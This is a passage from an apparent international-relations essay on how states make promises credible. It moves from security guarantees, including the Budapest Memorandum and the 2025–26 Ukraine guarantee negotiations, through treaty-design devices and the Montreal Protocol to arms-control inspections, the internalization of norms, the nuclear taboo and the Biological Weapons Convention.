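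The second answer is to station troops. The strategist Thomas Schelling wrote that the small Western garrison in Berlin could not stop a Soviet attack, but that its soldiers could die in a way that would force their governments to respond. In the example, public anger over dead soldiers might lower the government's payoff from standing aside by 15. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that small forces deter much, since an attacker can overrun them quickly and their deaths need not bring their government into the war. A government can also withdraw its troops, as the United States did from Beirut in early 1984, a few months after a bomb killed 241 of its servicemen.

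Reputation is the third reason for a guarantor to act. A state with many allies may honour a guarantee even when doing so harms it more than it directly helps, because abandoning one ally would alarm the others. If this adds another 10 to the losses from standing aside, they total 55 and the guarantor acts. Walter quotes President Clinton's warning in 1993, when he was under pressure to leave Somalia, that an early exit would damage American credibility with friends and allies. The troops had left by March 1994. Daryl Press found in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in several twentieth-century crises judged an opponent's threats by its current power and interests, and gave little weight to whether it had kept its word before. If he is right, reputation gives a guarantor less reason to act than its leaders suppose.

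These answers need not make intervention certain. If a violator would gain 20 when the guarantor did nothing and lose 60 when it responded, the violator would hold back once the chance of a response exceeded 25 percent. The side that relies on the guarantee needs much more confidence, because it suffers if the guarantor fails to act. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, later said that American retaliation needed only 5 percent credibility to deter the Soviet Union but 95 percent to reassure the European allies. So a guarantee strong enough to discourage an attack may still be too weak to persuade anyone to sign a settlement that relies on it.

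Outside enforcement can therefore replace trust between enemies, but only if the guarantor finds keeping its promise worthwhile without a further guarantor to enforce it.

### What Ukraine received in 1994

Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow kept control of the launch systems. In return for giving up the weapons, Ukraine asked for guarantees like those of an alliance. None of the nuclear powers would go that far, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). On 5 December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States instead signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine, which was joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons (*Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty*, 1994).

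In the memorandum, the three powers reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, would not threaten or use force against it, and would not coerce it economically. They would not use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear member of the treaty unless that member, together with a nuclear power, attacked them or their allies. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they would seek immediate action by the United Nations Security Council. All four signatories would consult if a question arose about these commitments.

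Nobody promised to defend Ukraine, arm it, station troops there or punish a violator. The pledge to go to the Security Council covered only nuclear aggression, and Russia has a veto there. The memorandum's English title refers to assurances, while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use the words for guarantees. All three texts are equally valid and contain the same commitments.

Russia broke its pledges when it annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Britain and the United States had pledged to restrain their own conduct and to consult. They consulted with Ukraine in March 2014, at a meeting Russia did not attend. They later sent weapons and imposed sanctions, though the memorandum did not oblige them to.

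The memorandum met none of Walter's conditions, and the state most likely to attack was one of the signatories. The case is often cited as proof that guarantees are worthless, but it is better evidence that a promise without enforcement adds little. It is harder to say whether a real guarantee would have stopped Russia. Estonia and Latvia joined NATO in 2004, and Russia had invaded neither by the time it attacked Kyiv in 2022, but that may be partly because it wanted Ukraine more.

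### The guarantees under discussion in 2025 and 2026

Walter expects states to manage without a guarantor because they keep their armies, and Ukraine would keep its own. The Coalition of the Willing, a group of mostly European states supporting Ukraine, calls that army the first line of defence. But Khaleej Times' *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026) reports that Russia's demands include the rest of the Donbas region and a cap on the size of Ukraine's army. The more of these terms Ukraine accepted, the closer it would come to the position of a civil-war party that has disarmed.

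In December 2025 the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner offered Ukraine guarantees "like" Article 5 of the NATO treaty. Article 5 treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but lets each ally decide what action is necessary, including whether to use force. Much of its credibility comes from the forces and joint command that back it, which copying the clause would not provide.

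On 6 January 2026 the Coalition of the Willing's *Paris Declaration* (2026) set out five elements, all to start only after a ceasefire:

- a ceasefire monitoring system, which the United States would lead under the proposal
- long-term military aid
- a multinational force, led by Europeans, to help rebuild Ukraine's army and deter attack
- binding commitments to support Ukraine if Russia attacked again
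- longer-term defence cooperation

The members agreed only to "finalise" the fourth, and said that it "may include" military force, intelligence, diplomacy or sanctions.

The US commitment weakened during drafting. A copy of the Coalition of the Willing's declaration on the Polish government's website still contains "a US commitment to support the force in case of attack", but the final text has only "the proposed support of the US". Stezhensky reported that the United States was not formally a signatory (*U.S. support clause vanishes from final Paris Declaration on Ukraine security*, 2026). In July the Coalition declared the force ready to operate, but again only after a credible end to hostilities (*Determined to accelerate progress to peace*, 2026).

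When the two sides met again in Berlin on 19 November 2026, Kushner said President Trump was ready to consider an arrangement modelled on Article 5. According to Zoria (2026), *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine*, he also said that any guarantee would go to Congress and must be unlikely ever to be used. A guarantee could meet the second requirement by deterring attack, but also by covering only settlements that already seem safe. In private, American negotiators had ruled out troops and bases in Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026). That removes the kind of signal that Walter thought made promises believable. President Zelensky said he had seen nothing on paper, and that Ukraine needed guarantees lasting decades rather than the two years left in Trump's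 term.

The Europeans have gone further. In the German government's *Joint Statement* (2026) from the same day, the leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine reaffirmed NATO members' pledge of €70 billion in military support for 2026 and at least as much for 2027. They also backed legally binding commitments to respond to new aggression, according to UNN's *European leaders and Ukraine issued a strong joint statement* (2026). But their governments had not yet decided which countries would send troops, under what mandate, or what those troops would do if Russia broke the ceasefire.

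Because the guarantees begin only with a ceasefire, Russia can prevent them by continuing to fight. Russian officials have called foreign troops in Ukraine "absolutely unacceptable" and a "legitimate target", although one American official told the Kyiv Independent that President Putin seemed more open in private to an arrangement like Article 5. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said any guarantee would have to be acceptable to Russia. But a guarantee helps Ukraine mainly by stopping Russia from doing something it might want to do, so one that Russia accepts easily may not offer much protection.

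The order of the talks is also in dispute. A day after the Berlin meeting, Trump said he did not want to discuss guarantees because "we got to get a deal first". In the civil wars that Walter studied, the parties often settled their political disputes first and security last, but many would not sign until they knew who would protect them. Sudan's rebels delayed signing until the Ethiopian emperor had given his word. Early in December NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the United States would take part in the guarantees after a lasting ceasefire or a peace agreement, but he did not say what it would commit to, according to UNN's *Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026).

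## The view that treaty terms can make keeping a promise worthwhile

Institutionalists, who think that international rules and bodies affect what states do, argue that an agreement's own terms can give the parties reasons to comply that an outside guarantor may fail to supply. They accept the realist premise that governments pursue their own interests, but they argue that the parties can write terms that make cheating easier to detect, less rewarding or more damaging to the cheater. Such terms can turn a bargain that would otherwise fail into one that enforces itself.

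Robert Keohane gave the argument its standard form in *After Hegemony* (1984). Hegemonic stability theory implied that cooperation on trade and money would decline as American dominance did. Keohane replied that governments would keep the regimes they already had because these would be hard to replace. Regimes give governments information about what others are doing and make each new bargain easier to reach. They also link many bargains together, so a government that cheats on one puts the others at risk. Leeds argues that provisions in a single agreement can stand in for a guarantor, and that the risk of betrayal does not always prevent governments from reaching a useful bargain.

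### What each device changes

The repeated game described earlier has payoffs of 3 for joint compliance, 1 for joint cheating and 5 for a lone cheater. A government that expects a response after one period keeps the bargain if its δ is at least 0.50. Each common treaty device changes one of these numbers.

Monitoring shortens the delay between a violation and the response, and governments can often make violations easier to detect by regulating something more visible. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and Downs and colleagues report that discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, which inspectors can check in port. Ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost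 perfect.

Staged exchange reduces what a party can gain by cheating at any one time. Suppose two governments each give up something worth 4 to the giver and 6 to the receiver. In a single exchange, a government that takes without giving saves 4. If they split the exchange into ten equal steps, it saves only 0.4 before the other side stops, and it gives up the net gain of 0.2 on every remaining step. A government would still gain by cheating on the last step, so the two need some continuing relationship, but it only has to be worth 0.4 to each of them instead of 4. START I, the Soviet–American treaty of 1991, spread its cuts in nuclear forces over three phases and seven years. Staging fails where a single step can be decisive, which is why Walter doubts that fighters in a civil war can disarm this way.

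Collateral lowers the threshold for δ in the same way as an exchange of hostages, but with money instead of people. When Iran released its American hostages in 1981, the United States unfroze Iranian assets, and $1 billion of them went into a Dutch account to pay American claims against Iran. Iran promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million but stopped doing so in 1992, so the money already deposited was a better safeguard than the promise to deposit more.

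Linked benefits raise the value of staying in an agreement. If the parties add a benefit worth 1 per period, such as trade or technical help, and withdraw it from any cheater they discover, the threshold for δ falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty links benefits in this way by promising its members access to civil nuclear technology.

Escape clauses are meant for temporary temptations. Suppose a recession raises the payoff to a lone cheater from 5 to 9 for one period. A government with a δ of 0.7 would comply in ordinary times but cheat during the recession. Now suppose the treaty lets it suspend its obligations for one period if it compensates its partner with 4. In the recession, the government gets 5 by suspending, compared with 3 by complying. Its partner gets 4, compared with nothing if the government cheated, and the agreement survives. In ordinary times, suspending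 would leave the government with only 1, so it complies. If the required compensation were too low, governments would suspend their obligations whenever it suited them, and if it were too high, they would cheat instead. Downs and colleagues think trade negotiators keep penalties moderate for this reason, since most leaders expect to need an exception someday.

A fixed duration helps a treaty when governments do not know who will benefit most from it. Barbara Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) models states that agree on terms for a set period, learn how the gains are divided and then renegotiate. She applies the model to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which at first ran for 25 years because West Germany and Italy, among others, would not accept a permanent commitment. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

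But the parties to an agreement with a known end have less to lose by breaking it as the end approaches. With the original payoffs, a government with a δ of 0.8 will comply in the last period only if it sees at least a one-in-four chance that complying will lead to permanent renewal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed only one extension. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* records that Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor ready.

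### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics factories, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A country that gave them up paid the whole cost but shared the benefit with everyone, so Barrett's coalition model implies that most countries would have done best to stay out of a treaty.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their production and consumption of the five main CFCs by 1998, and they used trade bans to make staying out expensive. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. They then closed their markets to non-members' refrigerators, car air conditioners and other listed goods containing CFCs.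 A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the Protocol's limits. The drafters wanted every country to join, and they wanted to keep manufacturers from moving to non-members.

In Barrett's example of trade bans among a hundred countries, restraint costs a country 2.5 and brings it a benefit of 1, so a country that joins a large coalition loses 1.5. If members and non-members stop trading with each other, and each such ban costs both countries 0.05, a country facing 65 members and 34 other outsiders loses 3.25 in trade by staying out and 1.70 by joining. The difference of 1.55 just covers the 1.5, so it joins, and every country that joins makes membership more attractive to the rest. With fewer than 65 members, it would stay out. The bans create an assurance game, in which the difficulty is reaching the critical number of members. The Protocol was to take effect only when at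 least eleven countries, with two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol also gave poorer countries reasons to join. They got ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund covered the added cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million for India and China if they joined, which both did. By 1997 the Protocol had 163 members, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. Members also tightened the limits, and rich countries agreed to end almost all CFC production by the end of 1995.

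The OECD warns that the effect of the bans is hard to separate from that of the money and the other terms. Downs and colleagues doubt that the Protocol achieved much, and cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler's conclusion that it codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make. The chemical company DuPont had announced in 1986 that substitutes could be on the market within five years, given the right incentives. Their criticism is fair for the 1987 targets but weaker for the later ones, and weaker still for countries such as India and China, whose use of CFCs was low and likely to grow.

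Other treaties restrict trade with non-members too. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, points to the conventions on endangered species and hazardous waste, and proposes similar terms for a climate agreement. Barrett cautions that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. CFCs went into a limited range of goods, while almost all production emits greenhouse gases, so a similar ban would do much more harm to the members that imposed it. Even the Montreal Protocol's members gave up on restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, after their experts found in 1993 that detecting such goods would cost far more than it was worth.

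### Whether treaties need enforcement or help

The managerial school, which Downs and colleagues criticize, prefers help to penalties, so its members would give less credit to the bans and more to the fund. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states usually try to keep their treaties. Officials cannot keep reweighing the advantages and disadvantages of every rule, so they follow the rules already in force. Years of negotiation within and between governments shape both the treaty and the parties' view of their own interests. Governments also feel obliged to keep their word, and they react differently to an act when it breaks a treaty. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system without a treaty against it, the United States would have made some limited military or political response. Building the same system in breach of the 1972 treaty would have damaged the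 whole relationship between the two countries.

On this view, repeated violations show that the original bargain did not suit those who had to live under it, and sanctions cannot make up for that because they are costly, hard to organize and may not work.

Chayes and Chayes present states' tendency to comply with treaties as an assumption that statistics could not prove or disprove. Nobody knows, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But if overall compliance cannot be measured, a good record of compliance is poor evidence that enforcement is unnecessary.

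Downs and colleagues look instead at treaties that required a lot of their parties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships, and its parties repeatedly broke it. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* exceeded their 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was 20 percent over its announced size. Neither vague wording nor a lack of money or skill can explain the excess weight.

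Trade rules became stricter over the following decades, and enforcement grew with them. Under the old trade regime, a government that lost a case could veto the ruling. When members agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and created the World Trade Organization, they made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Both schools also cite the tanker rules as evidence. The managerial scholars argue that the 1978 reform worked because it made violations visible, while Downs and colleagues argue that it worked because it made them costly. The reform did both, so it doesn't show which school is right.

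Downs and colleagues concede that some deep arms treaties, such as START I, had no formal provisions for enforcement, although they suspect that the Soviet Union's decline made those treaties less demanding than they look. They also grant that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

The two views are easier to reconcile in particular cases than in general. In 1995 Russia said that it could not end CFC production on time. The other members restricted its CFC exports, and donors paid to close its factories. Fines alone would have achieved little because Russia's treasury was nearly empty, while aid alone would have rewarded delay and encouraged other members to claim they could not afford to comply. Chayes and Chayes are the better guide when a government wants to comply but cannot, and Downs and colleagues are the better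 guide when it could comply but would gain a lot by cheating.

### Why rivals rarely limit their weapons

Arms control should be a good subject for treaty design, because rivals that arm in step pay heavily for little advantage. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to stop arming because inspectors who check compliance may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, which Coe and Vaynman find incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

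In their model, state B can arm in secret, and state A can respond with something costly, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up. Under a deal, A offers B better terms in their other disputes and B does not arm. Suppose avoiding conflict saves the two sides 5 in total, all of which A can offer B as a reward. Arming costs B 1 per period and has a one-in-five chance of success, which would improve B's position by 20. Ignoring discounting, one period of cheating is worth 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 to B.

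B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and A detects it. Let τ be the chance that A detects a failed attempt. B's expected loss is 5 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), so cheating stops being worthwhile when τ reaches 0.5. If success were worth 25 to B, τ would have to reach 0.75. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum value of τ the transparency requirement. If A can meet it with its own spies and satellites, A and B can make a deal without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise B has to allow inspections.

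But the more B opens up, the more A may learn about where B's forces are, how weak they are and how to strike them. Beyond some level of openness, A would do better to attack, or to build up its own arms, than to keep the deal. The security requirement is that openness not exceed this level. If A needs an openness τ of at least 0.5 to trust B, and B remains safe up to 0.7, any level in between will support a deal. If B is safe only up to 0.4, no deal is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

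Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, A would learn at once that B was arming and could respond as fast as it could with no deal. This result is more hopeful than the one about Fearon's gunslingers because A keeps its means of responding in this model. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

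They test the argument on three periods:

- **Iraq, 1991–2003.** Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors most wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that hid the weapons programmes, which also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.
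- **The great powers between the world wars.** They limited battleships, which take years to build and which spies can easily count. They could not agree on armies or aircraft, because civilians and civil factories could quickly be turned to war. Inspections would have helped, but Britain feared that they would reveal how few supplies it had. One minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".
- **The Cold War.** Satellites made it possible to count missile silos from above, and the superpowers agreed to limit launchers in 1972. Mobile medium-range missiles were harder to find, so a ban on them needed inspections. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own weapons plants. The INF Treaty of 1987 instead allowed continuous inspection at one production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile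 without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The evidence on what officials feared is strong, especially for Britain and Iraq. It is less clear that the trade-off was decisive. Coe and Vaynman argue that the Iraq War would not have happened without it, but overthrowing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and proof that he had no weapons might not have satisfied those who wanted him gone. The Soviet Union accepted inspections after 1985 partly because its leaders decided that the army's objections had more to do with hiding its own incompetence than with the risks of inspection. The Soviet shift therefore reflected a change in who judged the risk as much as a change in the risk itself. Vaynman later argued that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

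Coe and Vaynman suggest three ways to ease the trade-off. A neutral inspector could report only whether a state is complying, if both sides trust it to stay neutral and keep out spies. Better sensors could let states watch each other from a distance. Open societies, which have fewer secrets to protect, should find it easier to make deals with each other. The trade-off is worst for items that are small, quick to make and similar to civilian goods, and for states that keep such items near their military secrets.

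### Whether a leading power can bind itself

G. John Ikenberry extends the argument about treaty terms from single agreements to whole international orders. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that if the winner of a great war dominates weaker states, they will resist it or combine against it. Knowing that its power will fade, the winner can instead join institutions that limit how it uses that power. Weaker states then accept its leadership more readily, and it keeps a favourable order after its advantage has shrunk. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which worked through NATO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He adds that a democracy can make such promises more believable, because allies can watch its debates and lobby its officials, and because established institutions become hard to abandon.

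Recent American policy is a hard test of this claim. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, in 2020 (HCSS 2024). On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the country out of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement. In January 2026 he ordered it out of 66 more international bodies, including the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved. In most cases the terms for leaving required only notice, often of a year. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, Congress also required it to pay its dues before leaving, but it left in January 2026 owing about $260 million.

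Ikenberry wrote in 2017 that the United States had begun to sabotage the international order it had created. A defender of his theory could reply that most of these bodies never bound the United States tightly. The Paris agreement has no penalties, and a country that leaves still benefits from others' restraint. The January 2026 withdrawal order did not touch NATO, the IMF, the World Bank or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a military command, a veto or a dominant share of the votes, and where it would lose much more by leaving. This fits the institutionalist view that terms hold a state to the extent that they make leaving harmful to it. But this claim is narrower than Ikenberry's, because the United States stayed mostly where it had the most control.

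The withdrawals also weaken his point about democracy. One president could withdraw by executive order from agreements that earlier governments had spent years negotiating, and the next could rejoin as easily, as happened with the Paris agreement in 2021. Congress can make leaving harder, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. No court has ruled on whether that restriction is constitutional, and a president could still stay in the alliance but decline to defend its members.

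## The view that enforced rules become habits that need no enforcement

Guarantees and treaty terms work by changing what a government stands to gain or lose. But governments do not weigh gains and losses every time they follow a rule, as Chayes and Chayes observed. A foreign ministry that quarrels with an ambassador may expel him without calculating whether imprisoning him would serve it better. Constructivists, who argue that shared ideas help determine what states want, explain such behaviour by internalization, the stage at which a party follows a rule as a matter of course, without weighing punishment or gain.

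Proponents of this view accept that many rules begin in conquest or hard bargaining. They claim that a rule can gradually stop needing enforcement, so a settlement may outlast the balance of power or the guarantor that produced it.

### Three reasons for obeying a rule

Hurd argues in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* that people and states obey rules because of coercion, self-interest or legitimacy, the belief that one ought to obey. Each motive should leave different evidence.

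| Reason for obeying | What holds the party back | What an observer should see |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Fear of a stronger party | Heavy spending on surveillance, and little compliance when the enforcer is not looking |
| Self-interest | The benefits of complying | Constant recalculation, and a quick exit when something better appears |
| Legitimacy | A belief that the rule is right | Habitual compliance, with careful thought only before a breach |

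Most societies mix the three, and Hurd suspects that all modern democracies began as coercive relationships that their citizens later came to accept. Like Stephan, he warns that coercion can make people less willing to comply without it. So enforcement may give a rule time to become a habit, but it may also lead people to comply only when they are watched.

In the repeated game, internalization lowers the payoff to a lone cheater. Suppose that cheating a partner who complies lowers a government's own payoff by 1, from 5 to 4, because its leaders are ashamed or its officials rebel. The threshold for δ then falls from 0.50 to 0.33 if the other side responds after one period, and from 0.84 to 0.76 if the response takes four. If the payoff falls by 2, cheating yields no more than complying, so the threshold drops to zero and slow detection no longer matters. Hurd would object that this government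 is still calculating. In his account, a party that has internalized a rule does not calculate what it would lose by breaking it, because the rule has already shaped what the party wants.

Hurd's main example is the rule that states do not seize each other's territory. Canada could not stop an American invasion, and western European countries leave many of their borders undefended. If fear kept borders in place, weak states should often have disappeared, but in 1999 Hurd counted only one state, South Vietnam, that conquest had eliminated since 1945. Self-interest could explain this if conquest rarely benefits the conqueror. Hurd replies that foreign ministries would then keep checking whether that had changed, and he sees no sign that they do.

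This is weaker evidence than he suggests, since a government need not deliberate over an invasion that would obviously lose money. Some leaders also still deliberate over taking territory by force. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the presidency, Donald Trump declined to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, an American ally.

### How a norm spreads among states

A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for a certain kind of actor, such as a state or a doctor. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe three stages in a norm's development. In the first, campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, promote the norm. One was Henri Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the wounded on the battlefield of Solferino in 1859 and later helped to found the Red Cross and to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical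 staff as spoils of war. Once enough states have accepted the norm, it reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. Governments adopt the norm even without pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, want to belong, or want others to think well of them. In the last stage, internalization, people stop debating the norm.

Women's suffrage spread slowly at first and then quickly. Campaigners needed more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930, to win the vote in twenty states, about a third of the world's total in 1930. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations. Some 48 more countries did so in the next twenty years, many without such pressure. The campaign against land mines also sped up once about a third of states supported it. It had the support of sixty states in May 1997,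 and more than 120 signed a treaty banning the mines that December.

Finnemore and Sikkink treat the threshold as tentative. They have no theory of why norms tip, and they add that some states matter more than others. Britain and France made land mines, so their support in 1997 counted for more than that of a country that neither made nor used them. Both examples are norms that succeeded, so they cannot show how often a norm stalls after a third of states adopt it. By the early 1930s more than sixty states, including Germany, Italy and Japan, had joined the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of policy.

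A norm can cascade without the great powers. Petrova finds that the bans on land mines and cluster munitions spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them, and argues that great-power opposition can even help a norm spread. But these are the countries whose restraint would matter most. In a 1998 lecture, the American lawyer Harold Koh suggested that the United States might fully absorb the land-mine treaty within a decade, but it has still not joined.

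### How a rule takes root inside a state

Koh's lecture, later published as *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (1999), deals with what happens after a government signs an agreement. Koh ranks the ways conduct can match a rule. An English driver might keep left by coincidence, for convenience, to avoid a fine or a crash, or because he has come to think that is how one drives. Koh calls only the last case obedience. He thinks states reach it through a repeated process in which campaigners, officials and courts argue over what an international rule requires, and the answer then becomes part of domestic law and routine.

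The most concrete mechanism is the official whose job is to make sure the government complies. In 1988 a presidential proclamation extended American territorial waters from three miles to twelve. In 1992 the government began sending back Haitian refugees caught on the high seas, but it still gave hearings to those who reached American waters. That November the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida and prepared to return its passengers. After a Justice Department official learned of a legal opinion on the new limit, the Coast Guard consulted the government's lawyers and brought the boat ashore, though nobody had threatened the United States with a penalty.

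In the same episode, this mechanism led officials to uphold a precise limit that was already in their procedures, but not a contested duty that stood in the way of what the president wanted. The United States had also accepted a treaty against returning refugees to their persecutors, and Koh, who sued on the Haitians' behalf, argued that it applied on the high seas. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1993, and the returns continued. The policy changed only in 1994, after pressure from black members of Congress and their allies.

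Domestic groups can help sustain a rule when they benefit from it. Under the Montreal Protocol, chemical firms that had invested in substitutes for CFCs had reason to oppose a return to CFCs. A rule can also give other groups a legal argument. From 1980, American lawyers used an eighteenth-century statute to sue foreign torturers in American courts, and won rulings that torture violated American law as well as international law. Congress relied on those rulings when it passed a statute for torture victims in 1992, and Koh says the 1992 statute helped persuade reluctant officials to accept the UN convention against torture.

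Professional training shapes people's values before they take office. Finnemore and Sikkink note that medical schools train doctors to value life above all else, while armies train soldiers to sacrifice it for certain goals. The Red Cross helps governments teach the laws of war to their troops. Training can also lead professionals to resist a norm, as when economists at the World Bank resisted programmes aimed at basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the benefits.

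National identity is a looser mechanism. A government that wants its people to see it as modern or European may adopt the rules that such states follow, and Finnemore and Sikkink expect governments that are least sure of their standing to be the most eager to do this. Koh compares it to joining a church and changing one's conduct to match. His examples were Russia, Ukraine and Turkey, which had all joined the Council of Europe, the body that oversees the European human rights convention. Russia had been a member for 26 years when the Council expelled it in 2022 for invading Ukraine.

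### A test for internalization

A record of compliance doesn't show which of Hurd's three motives led a party to comply, because all three produce the same conduct. A stricter test counts a rule as internalized only if a party keeps it when it would benefit from breaking it and would go unpunished. Koh uses the same idea when he contrasts a driver who slows down at the sight of a police car with one who keeps to the speed limit on an empty road.

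Hurd thinks one version of this test makes no sense. A party that has absorbed a rule no longer sees breaking it as in its interest, so complying cannot be against its interest. The problem goes away if "interest" refers to things the party would want even if it hadn't absorbed the rule, such as land, money or military advantage.

This view is hard to test in practice because unpunished breaches are usually secret. Unless an enforcer has openly withdrawn, historians may not learn of a breach until decades later, from archives or defectors. Records of deliberation also help. If they show that leaders weighed the consequences of a breach and decided against it, the leaders did not comply out of habit, though the rule may have made those consequences worse.

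### The nuclear taboo

The nuclear powers have never accepted a general ban on using nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. She compared what American officials said to each other about using the bomb in 1945 and during the Korean, Vietnam and 1991 Gulf wars.

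In 1945 hardly anyone thought that a special rule applied to atomic weapons. By 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on using them. They evidently regarded it as other people's rule and an obstacle to policy. Before the Gulf War, the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked about nuclear options, and General Colin Powell answered that they were not going to let that genie loose. In Tannenwald's account, officials had at first worried about world opinion, but by then many believed that a civilized country does not use nuclear weapons.

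The record of nuclear non-use does not quite pass the test, because it is doubtful that using the weapons would have brought an advantage. Physicists who studied Vietnam for the Pentagon in 1966 concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage and might lead the Soviet Union to arm America's enemies with them. Powell had their use against Iraq studied, and found that seriously damaging one armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of small weapons. Russia has threatened to use nuclear weapons since 2022 and has not done so, but the United States had warned it of catastrophic consequences.

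*Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, tested whether Americans would still oppose using nuclear weapons when those weapons had a military advantage. Respondents read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and the story gave both options the same civilian death toll. When each had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent, about half did. Those who opposed a nuclear strike mostly feared setting a precedent that others would later use against the United States or its allies, a concern like that of players in a repeated game, who comply so that others will.

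Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), which gave respondents a scenario modelled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima in 1945. Iran has attacked an American warship, an invasion has stalled, and taking Tehran would cost another 20,000 American lives. The president could instead drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrender. About 56 percent preferred the nuclear bomb to the invasion when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 percent when it would kill two million. When conventional bombing would kill the same 100,000, 67 percent preferred it to the invasion. The difference of 11 or 12 points between nuclear and conventional bombing is a fair measure of how much these respondents objected to the weapon itself.

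A defender of Tannenwald can answer that her claim concerns officials, who have advisers, allies and real responsibility, while a survey respondent has a few minutes and a short list of options. That is a good answer, but outrage at home is one of the penalties that supposedly restrain an American president, and the surveys suggest that a president who could show a military benefit might not face it. The surveys are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary Americans have internalized the taboo, but much weaker evidence about the few people who would make the decision.

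### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, comes closer to testing this view. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and expanded its own weapons programme soon after signing it. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organization, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, which officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence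 in 1992.

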